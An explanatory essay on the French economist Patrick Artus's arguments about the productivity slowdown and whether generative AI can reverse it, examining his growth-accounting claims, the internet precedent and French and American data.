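# Patrick Artus on whether generative AI will revive productivity growth

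## What slowdown does Artus want explained, and why did computers and the internet not prevent it?

Output per worker in rich countries grows more slowly than it did two generations ago, and economists still disagree about why. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also argued about whether generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, can reverse the slowdown. The French economist Patrick Artus has addressed that question many times. He bases his answer on his explanation of the slowdown and his view of what the internet did and didn't do for productivity.

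Artus began his career in 1975 at INSEE, the French statistical office, moved to the OECD in 1980, and later ran research at the bank Natixis for 20 years before becoming its chief economist, according to Ipsos' *Patrick Artus* (2025), a biography from the polling company on whose board he sits. He teaches at the Paris School of Economics and now advises Ossiam, according to Les Rencontres Économiques' *Patrick Artus*. Ossiam is an asset manager and a subsidiary of Natixis Investment Managers. He writes notes there for a series called Flash Economie, and published about three a week in the second half of 2025. A typical note is a few pages long and contains a question, a bulleted answer, some charts, and references to a handful of published studies. Ossiam labels the notes marketing communications and warns that they do not follow the rules meant to keep financial research independent. Some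 are aimed directly at investors. In *Quelles actions acheter en raison du développement de l'intelligence artificielle ?*, for example, Artus and his research assistant Isabelle Gravet (2025) asked which shares to buy because of AI. The marketing label is a reason to check his claims against other people's work, but not to dismiss them, since most of his data come from standard statistical sources.

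### What the terms mean

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker in some of Artus's tables. It rises when people have more equipment to work with, and also when firms get more out of the same people and equipment. Growth accounting separates these. It credits each factor of production (an input such as capital, labour or energy) with part of the growth in output and leaves a remainder, which is the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP:

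output growth = sum over all inputs of (cost share × input growth) + TFP growth

Suppose capital accounts for a third of a country's costs and labour for two thirds, and that in one year capital grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and output by 2.5%. Capital then contributes 1 point of growth and labour about 0.7. The remaining 0.8 points are TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by 1.5%.

Artus, like many economists, treats TFP growth as a measure of technical progress, but it is a residual, so it depends on which inputs are subtracted. In the French Treasury study *Le numérique, principal facteur du décrochage de la productivité française*, Villani, Auger and colleagues (2026) define it as the growth that labour and capital do not explain. Artus and Gravet (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle, un quatrième facteur de production*, also subtract energy and AI, and their claim that AI lowers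 TFP growth depends on that choice. Computers are likewise subtracted, as capital, so a bank that buys them can raise its labour productivity a good deal while its TFP hardly changes.

### The slowdown in Artus's figures

Artus gives two starting dates for the slowdown. In *Neuf caractéristiques de la période présente qui la rendent particulière* (2026), a note he directed for the French association Le Cercle des économistes, he writes that productivity gains in the advanced economies have declined since the 1970s because total factor productivity (TFP) has grown more slowly. In *Pourquoi le ralentissement de la croissance ?* (2025), he dates the slowdown from the financial crisis of 2008–2009 and gives figures.

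| Average annual growth of output per worker | United States | Euro area | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2007 | 2.41% | 1.18% | 9.69% |
| 2010–2024 | 1.29% | 0.37% | 6.45% |
| 2017–2024 | 1.70% | 0.06% | 5.42% |

Output per worker would double in 29 years at the earlier American rate, 54 years at the later American rate, and nearly 190 years at the euro area's rate since 2010.

The bottom row overlaps with the row above, and a calculation from the two (not Artus's) implies that American growth fell below 1% a year between 2010 and 2016, then recovered roughly half of what it had lost. Most of that recovery came before generative AI was on sale. The top row, 1991–2007, is a high baseline because it includes a boom. Villani and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, place a peak in American productivity gains between 1995 and 2005, mainly in the digital sectors. Part of the slowdown Artus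 measures is the end of that boom. The table also begins too late to show the older decline, which he dates to the 1970s.

Gilbert Cette, another French economist, writes in *What is the future of productivity?* that today's potential productivity gains are among the lowest in more than a century, excluding wartime. He blames the financial crisis and a delay in putting new technologies to use, which he considers long-lasting but temporary. Most of the causes Artus gives, by contrast, would not fade on their own.

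Artus starts from the paradox that productivity has slowed even though spending on research and development has kept rising. One explanation he takes from the economist Ufuk Akcigit is that very large firms crowd out smaller, more innovative ones and spend their research budgets defending market share. Another is that research yields less than it used to, so that each new drug, for example, takes more researchers and money than the last. The study he cites for this covers only pharmaceutical companies.

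Artus also cites falling adult skills as an explanation. In the OECD's survey of adult skills, the American score fell from 261 to 251 between 2016 and 2023, the French from 258 to 253 and the Italian from 249 to 240. The timing weakens this explanation, because the scores fell years after productivity had slowed, and the American drop coincides with the years in which American productivity picked up again. By Artus's figures, the share of American adults whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree also rose, from about 21% in 2010 to 25% in 2023, so any loss is in skills rather than years of schooling.

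Artus also points out that since 2012 world trade in goods has grown more slowly than world output, which ended a long period of gains from opening markets. In the 2026 note he adds that lower real interest rates may have led firms to invest in projects with poor returns, since a project can earn less and still be worth funding when borrowing is cheap. He lists ageing and shrinking populations as a drag on potential growth, though he also expects them to encourage the use of robots, as they already do in Japan and South Korea.

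All of these causes are plausible, and several are supported by a large literature. But the August 2025 note does not include an estimate of how much each one contributed to the slowdown. That makes it hard to tell how much AI would have to offset, or whether it would act on the most important causes, since it might make research cheaper but would do little about trade.

### Who gained from computers, the makers or the users?

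Computers greatly raised productivity in the industries that make them and the services built on them. Villani and colleagues calculate that between 1997 and 2019, output per hour in the digital producing sectors (electronics, telecoms, software and other information services) doubled in France and rose fivefold in the United States. In all other sectors, it rose by 24% in France and 33% in the United States, or 1.0% and 1.3% a year.

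The fast-growing digital sector did not pull the rest of the economy along, largely because its share of the economy barely changed. The volume of American digital output rose 5.3 times over those years, but prices fell so quickly that the sector's share was 7.9% in 1997 and 8.3% in 2024. In France it went from 6.1% to 6.0%. A sector of that size can add about half a percentage point a year to national productivity growth when it is doing extremely well. For productivity to grow faster than that, the other nine tenths of the economy have to change how they work.

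Artus made much the same point in a Natixis note, arguing that the United States had gained from using new technologies across the economy rather than from having a large technology sector. His view had changed little by January 2026, when he attributed Europe's lag to low research spending, limited investment in technology and strong job protection, according to the summary in *Patrick Artus*, a page of his columns on the Swiss financial site Allnews.

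The Treasury study allows a fairly direct test. Its authors sort the economy into digital producers, intensive users of digital technology (retail and wholesale trade, finance, business services and some manufacturing) and everything else. They then work out what each sector contributed to the growth of output per hour, with this formula:

contribution = (share of value added × growth of the sector's hourly productivity) + (share of value added − share of hours) × growth of the sector's hours

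The first term measures productivity growth within the sector, and the second measures the effect of labour moving between sectors. A sector that produces more per hour than average has a larger share of value added than of hours, so growth in its hours raises the national average, while growth in a less productive sector's hours lowers it. Subtracting the French contributions from the American ones breaks down the gap between the two countries.

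American hourly productivity grew 0.6 points a year faster than French productivity between 1997 and 2019. Digital producers and intensive users each added 0.4 points to the gap, while the rest of the economy reduced it by 0.2 because France did slightly better there. Among the intensive users, the largest contributions came from trade and from administrative and support services, at a little over 0.1 points each.

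So Artus is half right. The use of digital technology mattered about as much as he thought, and it mattered in ordinary service industries, but the producers mattered just as much. His claim partly holds if it is only about the size of the digital sector. A rough calculation from the Treasury's figures, ignoring movements of labour, suggests that if the French digital sector had been as large as the American one but had kept its own pace of improvement, the gap would have narrowed by only about 0.06 points a year. Nearly all of the producers' 0.4 points comes from American firms improving faster than French ones.

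Other estimates support his account less. Villani and colleagues cite a Banque de France study that attributes 68% of the gap between 2000 and 2019 to three high-technology sectors. They also cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which attributes most of Europe's shortfall to digital producers. The results depend on the years, weights and sectors chosen. The same study includes a separate American estimate that digital producers supplied 45% of American TFP growth from 1988 to 2023, while making up about 8% of GDP.

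The Treasury's figures also don't measure quite what Artus asserts. They classify whole industries as "intensive users", and an industry can use a lot of software but become more productive for some other reason. American retailers, for example, could also build large stores on the edge of town, which French planning rules restricted. Still, there is evidence that use itself matters. OFCE (2024), a Paris research institute, found that between 1995 and 2019 gains in sectors that rely heavily on information technology exceeded those in other sectors by 22.3 points in the United States and 14.3 in France. The Treasury also cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on American multinationals, whose lead in adopting the technology gave their subsidiaries an advantage in the European market too, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to local rules.

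### The internet, low-skilled jobs and older revolutions

In the 2026 note, Artus writes that the internet's effect on labour productivity is still disputed because its spread created a very large number of low-skilled jobs, for instance in transport and logistics. Online shopping makes selling more efficient, but it also requires warehouse staff and drivers.

This effect can be strong. In a hypothetical economy, 50 workers in one sector each produce 100 and 50 in another each produce 50, so the average is 75. A new technology then raises productivity in the first sector by 20%. If nobody changes sector, the average rises to 85, a gain of 13%. If ten workers move from the first sector to the second, the average rises only to 78, a gain of 4%.

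The Treasury breakdown is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. Transport and storage is in the group of sectors where the United States did slightly worse than France, but that group also includes construction, health care, farming and property. The published results also do not separate the movement of workers between sectors from progress within each sector.

Artus gives conflicting answers on whether AI will repeat the pattern. He warns that it could push workers out of the sectors that use it and into low-skilled ones, which would reduce the overall gain. But he also says it should change the structure of employment differently from the internet, because the tasks it can take over are fairly skilled and often done by young people. This difference may matter less than he suggests. AI might remove more skilled jobs, and unless the displaced workers find equally productive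 work, that would lower average productivity just as the internet did by adding low-skilled jobs.

Artus says very little about steam and electricity, although they are the precedents that best support patience. His 2026 note only lists the two industrial revolutions, which he dates to 1770–1850 and 1850–1914, as earlier periods of new technology. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, observed in June 2026 that both technologies spread gradually and that the productivity gains were gradual too. If AI follows the same pattern, a few years of flat productivity would not show that it has failed. The internet, the only precedent Artus examines in detail, is less encouraging, because growth sped up for a decade in one country, and much less in Europe, before the effect faded.

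### Technology shares in 2000 and now

Artus also compares today's stock market with that of the internet boom. He is struck by how much of the American market's value is concentrated in the "Magnificent Seven", the large American technology companies Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. He calls the situation "assez similaire" (fairly similar) to that of 2000, just before internet shares collapsed. Investors are again counting on a new technology to raise profits enough to justify share prices. The investment boom also looks similar. INSEE (2026) estimated that investment in computer equipment and software added 0.6 points to American growth in 2025, comparable with its contribution in the late 1990s.

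Artus worries about a fall in share prices. Households that feel poorer spend less, and governments and central banks, which cut short earlier crashes with public spending and low interest rates, may have less room to do so now. The American economist Jason Furman has since tested the fear about household spending and found it exaggerated. Consumers contributed less to the 2001 recession than to any other since the war, according to Furman (2026), in *Les ménages américains peuvent faire face à un krach boursier*, and American households have spent only about one cent of each dollar gained in the recent rise. In *Les deux moteurs du boom de l'IA*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that a complete reversal of the AI boom would reduce growth by about half a point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. That would be painful, but well short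 of a recession. Furman does not treat this estimate as conclusive, and a model that is roughly symmetrical between booms and busts may miss a financial panic.

A crash in AI developers' shares would be even weaker evidence about productivity. A share price depends on the profits investors expect from one company, while productivity gains can occur anywhere in the economy. If AI developers compete hard, their prices fall and their customers keep most of the benefit. Artus made a related argument in December 2025, when he warned that the developers' return on capital would fall because they have to invest so much. That alone could lower their share prices, even if every user of their models were better off.

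The last bubble burst in 2000, when internet shares collapsed in the middle of the decade in which American productivity gains peaked. The European Central Bank (ECB) noted in August 2026 that railways, electricity and radio were also transformative technologies that went through a boom and a bust.

Artus allows for one case in which shares and productivity fall together. If companies have overinvested, he writes, both the valuations and the hopes for productivity will need correcting. Data centres that nobody needs add to the capital stock and produce nothing. AI shares have been in a sharp correction since October 2026, according to Boursorama's *Avant les interrogations sur l'IA, des bulles spéculatives* (2026). Investors cannot tell from the price movement alone which of the two cases they are in, and would have to check whether the firms buying AI are producing more per hour.

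## What does Artus say AI will do to productivity?

Artus expects AI to raise labour productivity growth but lower total factor productivity (TFP) growth. He set out these two predictions together in September 2026. A year earlier, writing mainly about France, he saw little prospect of a productivity recovery there.

### From French stagnation to American growth

In October 2025, Artus argued that France could reduce its public deficit only through a strong recovery in productivity, which he called "peu vraisemblable" (unlikely), or through public spending cuts, which he called very unpopular. In early November, he described employment as France's only source of progress. He predicted zero growth because shrinking apprenticeship subsidies and the paused pension reform would stop employment from rising, which implies that productivity was contributing nothing. He was writing three years after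 the release of ChatGPT, so he can't have expected AI to lift French productivity soon.

In a January 2026 column on AI's effect on workers, Artus predicted that labour productivity would rise in the sectors that use AI, but that the people who lost their jobs would find low-skilled work in unsophisticated industries. The overall productivity gain is therefore uncertain, as with the internet.

By September Artus was more definite. He and Gravet expect AI to cut jobs in some sectors and add them in others, without destroying employment overall. They write that any extra GDP growth from AI will raise labour productivity growth, and they show that American output per hour has accelerated since 2022.

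Artus's view changed less than it seems to have, because he had switched from writing about France to writing about the United States. He had long thought that American firms use new technology better than European ones, so he can be gloomy about France and fairly hopeful about the United States without contradicting himself. His method changed more, from following workers between sectors in January to adding up the inputs that AI requires in September and asking how much growth would be left over.

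### AI as a fourth factor of production

Artus takes the idea of AI as a factor of production from Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the US Federal Reserve, who suggested it at Jackson Hole, the central bankers' annual conference in Wyoming. According to the bank ODDO BHF (2026), Warsh is convinced that AI will bring faster growth without inflation, which would logically lead to lower interest rates for a long time. Alan Greenspan took a similar view of computers when he ran the Federal Reserve in the 1990s.

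Artus and Gravet treat AI as a factor of production and measure it in tokens, the units of about four characters by which developers price the use of language models. A firm's total cost is the cost of its capital, labour, energy and tokens. They cite Warsh's figures for the United States, where spending on tokens has risen by 500% in a year and now exceeds $100 billion a year.

AI's eventual share of total cost depends partly on competition between developers. If they compete hard, the price of a token will be close to the cost of producing one more. If a few firms dominate, the price will include an extra margin. Artus and Gravet conclude that AI's share will probably be large, but they don't give a figure.

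Token spending is still small. They put American AI investment at $580 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Token spending of $100 billion is therefore about 0.3% of GDP, while labour makes up well over half of costs in most countries. If token spending kept growing sixfold a year, it would reach nearly 2% of GDP in one year and 11% in two, but that growth rate is measured from a very low base and may not continue.

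Artus and Gravet then ask whether AI replaces the other factors of production or needs more of them. They think it clearly needs more capital and energy. Citing Goldman Sachs, they put world investment spending on AI at $1 trillion in 2026.

| AI investment | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) | 2028 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US GDP | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of world GDP | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

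INSEE's *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026) supports the link with capital. It finds that American demand for AI since late 2022 has shown up mainly as faster business investment in computer hardware, software and data centres.

Artus and Gravet cite the International Energy Agency's figure of 450 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity used by data centres in 2024. They expect this could reach 1,000 TWh in 2030 and 1,300 TWh in 2035. Data centres' share of world generation, which is 31,000 TWh, would rise from 1.5% in 2024 to 3.2% in 2030, and they mention other estimates of up to 4%. The 3.2% is a little high because they divide the 2030 figure by today's generation, which will have grown by then. The United States accounts for 40% of the world's data-centre electricity use. They report that Bloomberg expects data centres there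 to use 20% of the electricity produced in 2035, up from 6% in 2025.

These figures show that producing AI takes a lot of capital and electricity, but they show less about the firms that use it. A law firm that buys tokens may not need any new equipment, and might even need less office space. Data-centre construction therefore can't show whether AI makes other firms' machines more valuable.

### How labour productivity can speed up while TFP growth falls

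In the September note, Artus and Gravet conclude that AI reduces total factor productivity (TFP) growth but raises labour productivity growth. TFP growth is the part of GDP growth that growth in inputs doesn't explain. They argue that AI makes capital, energy use and token use grow very fast, and that these additional inputs account for the additional GDP. They consider AI's effect on employment ambiguous, but expect labour productivity growth to rise because GDP grows faster.

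There is nothing contradictory about this, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| Annual growth, in % or percentage points | Before AI | With AI | With AI and faster output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of all inputs | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Output | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Hours worked | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TFP (output minus inputs) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Labour productivity (output minus hours) | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

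In the first two columns, labour productivity growth goes from 1.4% to 2.5% while TFP growth falls from 0.6% to zero. The following identity shows where the acceleration comes from:

labour productivity growth = (contribution of all inputs − growth of hours) + TFP growth

The bracketed term measures the growth in capital, energy and AI per hour of work. It is 0.8 points before AI and 2.5 with AI. Workers produce more because they have far more equipment and software, all of which the economy pays for. Zero TFP growth means roughly that output rises only because these inputs do.

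The first result matters more for wages in the short run, since output per hour sets a rough limit on what employers can pay. But growth that comes only from adding inputs is costly to maintain, because someone has to keep financing the data centres.

It also matters for Warsh's hopes about inflation. In growth accounting, if firms' costs and revenues match, output prices rise as fast as the average price of inputs, minus TFP growth. Suppose wages and other input prices rise by 3% a year on average. With TFP growth of 0.6%, output prices rise by 2.4%. With none, they rise by the full 3%. Artus borrows Warsh's description of AI, but a fall in TFP growth would make growth without inflation harder to achieve. (The inference is not his.)

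### Does fast input growth lower TFP?

In the third column of the table, inputs grow as fast as in the second, but output grows by 3.6% and TFP growth is back at 0.6%. This is a problem for Artus because it shows that we can't infer TFP growth from fast input growth alone. We also need to know how much extra output the inputs produce, which Artus and Gravet don't estimate. They state that the additional inputs account for the additional GDP, but this is the conclusion they need to prove.

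Suppose a firm spends another $1 million on tokens. If its output rises by $1 million, the added input accounts for all of the added output, and TFP doesn't change. TFP rises if output grows by $1.5 million and falls if it grows by only $700,000. A well-run firm won't keep paying $1 million for $700,000 of output. So if inputs earn roughly what they add, as growth accounting ordinarily assumes, AI would leave TFP growth about where it was. AI would lower TFP growth only if firms got less from their spending than they paid.

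That could well be happening. A company may pay for tokens for a year or two before it works out how to use them, and a half-used data centre adds to capital before it adds much to output. Artus had come close to this argument in December 2025, when he warned about AI developers' return on capital. If he had used it in September, his conclusion would have been better supported. But it would also have been a conclusion about a phase of heavy investment, which would end if firms learned to use what they had bought or stopped buying it.

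Another reading makes his statement true almost by definition. If growth accounts leave tokens out, whatever AI adds to its users' output shows up in the residual as TFP growth. Once tokens count as an input, their contribution moves out of the residual, and measured TFP growth falls. This accounting change doesn't affect output.

A further difficulty comes from what Artus wrote in August 2025 about economies with increasing returns to scale, where doubling every input more than doubles output. He concluded, among other things, that the United States has larger productivity gains than Europe. Standard growth accounting assumes constant returns, so it records any benefit of scale as TFP. If 1% more of every input gives 1.1% more output, the 3.0 points of input growth in the table produce 3.3% output growth, and TFP appears to grow by 0.3% without any technical progress. If the American economy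 works as he described, an AI investment boom should raise measured TFP growth.

His claim about labour productivity also holds only if growth in hours worked rises by less than GDP growth does. In the table, if output growth rose from 2.2% to 3.0% and growth in hours from 0.8% to 1.6%, labour productivity would still grow by 1.4%. Artus and Gravet call AI's effect on employment ambiguous, so they can't assume this won't happen. But a jobs boom of that size seems unlikely, and their claim about labour productivity is much safer than their claim about TFP.

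The acceleration in American productivity they point to doesn't prove that AI raises productivity, because it began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and few firms can have been using ChatGPT by then. The BNP Paribas economist Anis Bensaidani (2026), in *United States*, attributes the acceleration more to earlier investment and to changes since the pandemic, such as remote working.

### How large are the extra inputs?

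Artus and Gravet describe all three inputs as growing very rapidly. However, growth accounting weights each input's growth by its share of costs. Their figures can be used to roughly estimate each input's contribution in the United States, although they don't do this themselves.

Electricity matters least. If data centres rise from 6% to 20% of American generation in ten years and all other use stays flat, total generation has to grow by about 1.6% a year. Even if electricity made up 5% of all costs in the economy, that would contribute less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Data centres can therefore hardly affect national TFP through electricity use, though they may still cause serious trouble for local grids and electricity bills.

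Tokens contribute more than their small share suggests, because their use is growing so fast. For changes this large, growth accountants usually multiply the average cost share over the year by the natural logarithm of the growth factor:

contribution = average cost share × ln(growth factor)

Token spending has risen from about 0.05% of GDP to about 0.31% in a year, an average of 0.18%. If the price has been stable, as Artus and Gravet believe, the quantity has grown sixfold, a log increase of about 1.8. Multiplying this by the average share gives a contribution of about 0.3 percentage points, which is large for an input that barely existed a few years ago.

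Capital's contribution is the hardest to estimate. Suppose AI equipment must earn 30 cents a year for each dollar invested, to cover financing and the rapid ageing of chips. Investment of 1.8% of GDP then adds at most about half a percentage point to growth. It adds less once some of the money goes to replacing old equipment, and replacement will take a growing share. In the forecasts above, American AI investment rises by 0.7% of GDP in 2027 but only 0.3% in 2028.

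Altogether this comes to a bit less than one percentage point a year, so the invented example, in which inputs contribute 1.4 points more than before, exaggerates the effect. But nearly a point a year is still large compared with rich countries' usual TFP growth, which would fall sharply if the spending produced nothing, so Artus is right to take the scale of the inputs seriously.

### Counting the same resources twice

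That total is too high, because the price of a token already includes the cost of the servers and electricity used to produce it. Subtracting all three from GDP therefore deducts some of the same resources twice.

In a hypothetical economy with one bank and one AI developer, the bank uses 900 of its own labour and capital, buys 100 of tokens, and sells services for 1,000. The developer spends its 100 on its own staff and servers. National accounts subtract intermediate inputs, which are what firms buy from each other and use up, so the bank adds 900 to GDP and the developer adds 100, for a total of 1,000. But if we add up labour, capital and tokens as separate factors, they cost 1,100, which is more than the economy produces.

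The solution is to measure gross output, which counts everything firms sell, including sales to one another. In this example, gross output is 1,000 of banking plus 100 of tokens, or 1,100, which matches total cost. An analysis that treats energy and AI as factors needs this measure, and economists often use it for single industries. Artus and Gravet, however, write about GDP. GDP already excludes the tokens and energy that firms buy, so deducting them again makes TFP growth look lower than it is.

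Their prediction is therefore hard to test against published statistics. The usual definition of national TFP, including the French Treasury's, counts only labour and capital as inputs. Under that definition, a bank that used cheap tokens to produce far more would help raise national TFP. Official TFP growth could speed up while TFP growth in Artus's sense slowed.

But both methods count data centres as capital, so if developers build too many, TFP growth falls in the official figures as well. This makes overinvestment the part of his argument that a reader could look for in the data.

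### Has the price of AI stabilised?

Dividing firms' spending on AI by its price gives the amount they use. Artus and Gravet write that the price of a token has roughly stabilised, citing the AI Token Price Index. But a token is only a unit of text, and the same price may buy a better model than it did a year ago, so the price of a given level of ability may have fallen.

Suppose a law firm always uses the best model available and pays $10 per million tokens, the same as a year ago, but the model has improved. A small model costing $1 per million tokens can now do the work that required the best model a year ago, so the price of that work has fallen tenfold. Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same task, so six times as many tokens may mean more or less than six times as much work.

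The choice of price matters a lot in growth accounting. If spending on AI rises sixfold at a stable price, the quantity of AI also rises sixfold. If the price falls tenfold, as in the invented example, the quantity rises 60-fold, and since ln 60 is about 4.1, AI's contribution goes from about 0.3 points to about 0.7. This seems to help Artus, because subtracting a much larger AI input lowers the TFP growth of the firms using AI.

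But the developers sell those same tokens. If their customers have bought 60 times as much AI, the developers have produced 60 times as much, with far less than 60 times the staff, chips and electricity, so their TFP growth is very high. When that growth is weighted by their sales, the faster price fall adds about 0.4 points to national TFP growth, the same amount that it takes away from the users. For tokens that one domestic firm sells to another, the choice of price affects only which industry the progress is attributed to. Tokens sold to households or abroad are part of GDP, and for those a faster price fall raises measured growth.

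The right figure is probably somewhere between a stable token price and the tenfold fall in the example. Using a stable token price assumes that this year's models are no better than last year's, which is plainly wrong. The tenfold fall is for a fixed level of performance, and many customers would rather pay for a better model than get last year's performance for a tenth of the price. But even if prices fell only to a half or a third of their level each year, that would mean rapid technical progress in an industry whose sales are growing sixfold. By treating AI purely as an input, Artus leaves out the productivity of the firms that make it.

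## What must happen, in his view, for AI to raise productivity across the economy?

AI developers are still too small to raise a country's productivity by themselves, however efficient they become. Most of the gain has to come from the firms that buy AI, and several of Artus's notes discuss what could prevent it. Firms may use the technology without reorganising around it, or lack the skills and capital to do so. Workers who lose their jobs may move to less productive ones. The developers may also keep most of the gain.

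### Adoption

In a comparison of countries, Artus found that the adoption of new technologies goes together with a competitive industry, but not with larger productivity gains across the economy. This result fits poorly with his view that the United States got ahead by using technology widely. In *Economics*, a column for the site Polytechnique Insights, he cites the American case as evidence that investment in new technologies and productivity rise together.

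Both findings could be right. Manufacturing is a modest part of a rich economy, so a country can equip its factories well and win export markets while its shops, hospitals and offices work as they did before. Neither correlation is strong evidence of cause, though, because firms invest more when business is good, and output per worker also tends to rise then.

*L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports how French firms use AI, based on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms between 25 February and 3 April 2026. Genre and Parpais weighted the answers by firm size and sector. The survey covers manufacturing, construction and many market services, which make up about half the French economy. It leaves out finance and retail and wholesale trade. Among industries that use computers heavily, trade was one of the two that contributed most to the American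 lead.

Among firms with at least 20 employees, 67% use generative AI, although most of these describe their use as limited or experimental. Of the users, 31% have already seen a productivity gain, or 22% of all firms. Only 6% of users call the gain significant.

The way firms use AI probably explains much of this. About 74% of users apply it mainly in support functions such as sales, administration and accounting, and only 14% mainly in production. In information and communication, by contrast, 55% use it mainly in production or research, and firms in that sector are among the most likely to report gains. This fits Artus's view that adoption alone does little. But a language model can do more of a software company's work than a builder's, so deeper integration may not be the cause. Genre and Parpais say the link needs further study.

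The survey doesn't measure the size of the gains, because managers reported only whether AI had raised productivity, defined as sales per employee. If the 22% of firms had each gained 5% over three years and the others nothing, the average gain (for firms of equal size) would be 1.1%, or less than 0.4% a year. Sales per employee also rise when a firm raises its prices or pays a supplier for work that its own staff used to do. Managers are more hopeful about the next three years. Of the firms that use AI or plan to do so in 2026, 60% expect a gain and 17% expect a significant one.

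### Skills, investment and research

Artus blames part of the slowdown on the fall in adult skills measured by the OECD. The French survey suggests that skills matter most once a firm has started using AI. Among firms that don't use it, 49% say they have no use for it and 24% say they lack technical skills. Among firms that do, a lack of technical skills is the most common obstacle, at 33%. The OECD tests different skills, including reading and arithmetic. A firm can train its staff to use AI, but a country may have to wait for a new generation to leave school before its adults read better.

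Artus estimates that avoiding the productivity slowdown would have required raising investment in new technologies by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points of GDP, or research and development spending by 1 to 2.2 points. In an economy with a GDP of €3 trillion, the extra investment would come to between €36 billion and €78 billion a year.

American AI investment in 2026, at 1.8% of GDP, falls inside Artus's range for new technologies. This does not show that the United States has met his condition, because most of the money goes into the capacity to produce AI, and he argued that users mattered more in the case of the internet. Some of the AI investment may also replace other technology investment that firms would have made anyway. The French survey found much less activity among users. Among firms using generative AI, the share that had raised investment because of it was only 15 percentage points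 higher than the share that had cut investment.

The estimate for research has a different weakness. If research yields less than it used to, as Artus argues, a calculation based on past results would understate how much more research a country needs. AI could make research cheaper, and a country might then get more innovation without the extra 1 to 2.2 points of spending.

### Why Europe lags

*Le décrochage productif français et la sous-performance des secteurs intensifs en TIC* (Bock and Gelman, 2024) puts hourly productivity in the euro area at 98% of the American level in 1995 and 82% in 2019. American productivity therefore grew about 0.7 points a year faster over those 24 years. Artus often uses GDP instead, which rose by 34% in the United States and 21% in the European Union between 2010 and 2023. This exaggerates the difference, because the American population grew by roughly 8%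 over that period and the EU's by roughly 2%. The gap in GDP growth per person is less than half as large.

Asked about Europe's main weaknesses in *Entretien avec Patrick Artus* (Marty, 2026), Artus endorsed Mario Draghi's finding that Europe has invested far less than the United States in several breakthrough fields. He also pointed to a lack of venture capital and difficulty turning research into industrial products. In a January 2026 column summarised by Allnews, he argued that Europe needs to exploit economies of scale, which requires a large single market and companies able to operate across it.

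In *Si le rendement du capital est faible en Europe*, Artus (2025) writes that European companies earn a low return on capital because they spend too little on research, new technologies and robots, and because employees receive a larger share of income than in the United States. Low returns could easily cause low investment too, since a company that expects a low return has little reason to invest. Weak investment and weak profits may therefore sustain each other in Europe, which would make the lag harder to end than if the only problem were too little spending.

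He also blames strong employment protection. Suppose an AI tool costs €10,000 a year and does work for which a firm pays €50,000 in wages. If dismissing the employee costs €20,000, the firm recovers the money in six months. If dismissal costs €100,000, it takes two and a half years, by which time a better tool may be available. The firm might reasonably wait, or use AI only for small tasks that don't affect anyone's job.

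Job protection alone can't explain the lag, since the euro area nearly matched American productivity in 1995, when its labour laws were at least as strict as they are now. But it could matter more when a new technology requires firms to reorganise. Artus favours combining European-level reforms with national ones inspired by the Nordic countries, particularly Sweden and Denmark. Denmark makes it fairly easy to dismiss workers but supports the unemployed generously and retrains them, which would help with the next difficulty he raises.

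### Where displaced workers go

Artus predicted in January 2026 that displaced workers would end up in low-skilled jobs. How much this matters depends on how many have to move. In the earlier example, 50 workers produce 100 each, another 50 produce 50 each, and the first group becomes 20% more productive. The example assumed that ten people moved, but in practice the number depends on whether the first sector can sell more. If it can't, it needs only 41.7 workers to produce what it did before, and 8.3 have to leave.

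| What happens to the workers | Total output | People in work | Output per worker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 7,500 | 100 | 75.0 | |
| Nobody moves | 8,500 | 100 | 85.0 | +13.3% |
| 8.3 move to the second sector | 7,917 | 100 | 79.2 | +5.6% |
| 8.3 become unemployed | 7,500 | 91.7 | 81.8 | +9.1% |

In Artus's case, shown in the third row, the workers' move wipes out more than half of the potential gain. The economy is still better off, because the first sector produces as much as before and the workers who moved add something in their new jobs. The gain would vanish completely only if about 14 of the 50 workers moved and the first sector's output shrank by 14%, even though AI had made that sector more productive. Reallocation can therefore make the gain disappointing, but it can hardly cancel it unless demand for the first sector's products falls.

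The last row shows how labour productivity can mislead. Output per worker rises more when the displaced workers are unemployed than when they take low-skilled jobs, even though the country produces less. A government that judged its policies only by labour productivity would have reason to prefer unemployment. Europe's job protection slows AI adoption, which Artus regrets, but it may also prevent some of the moves into low-skilled work that he fears.

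How many workers leave depends largely on prices. If firms pass the whole productivity gain on to their customers, employment in the first sector is:

jobs = 50 × 1.2^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. When ε is zero, customers buy no more than before and 41.7 jobs remain. When it is 1, sales grow just enough to preserve all 50 jobs. When it is 1.5, the sector ends up with almost 55 jobs because lower prices increase sales even more.

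If firms don't cut their prices, sales won't grow for that reason, and the result is close to Artus's case. The Banque de France survey gives him some support on this point. The share of firms that expect AI to raise their selling prices over the next three years is 6 percentage points higher than the share that expect it to lower them. Firms that expect to employ fewer people because of AI outnumber those that expect to employ more by 14 points. So far, though, the employment margin among users of generative AI is only 2 points.

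### American jobs from June to August 2026

By September, Artus had added American figures to the argument. He and Gravet sorted sectors into three groups according to AI's relationship with labour.

| Sector | Change in jobs, June–August 2026 | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| Information | −37,000 | AI replaces workers |
| Finance | −20,000 | AI replaces workers |
| Goods production | +80,000 | AI complements workers |
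| Professional services | +61,000 | AI complements workers |
| Education and health | +91,000 | AI has no notable effect |

They expect both the losses and the gains to grow.

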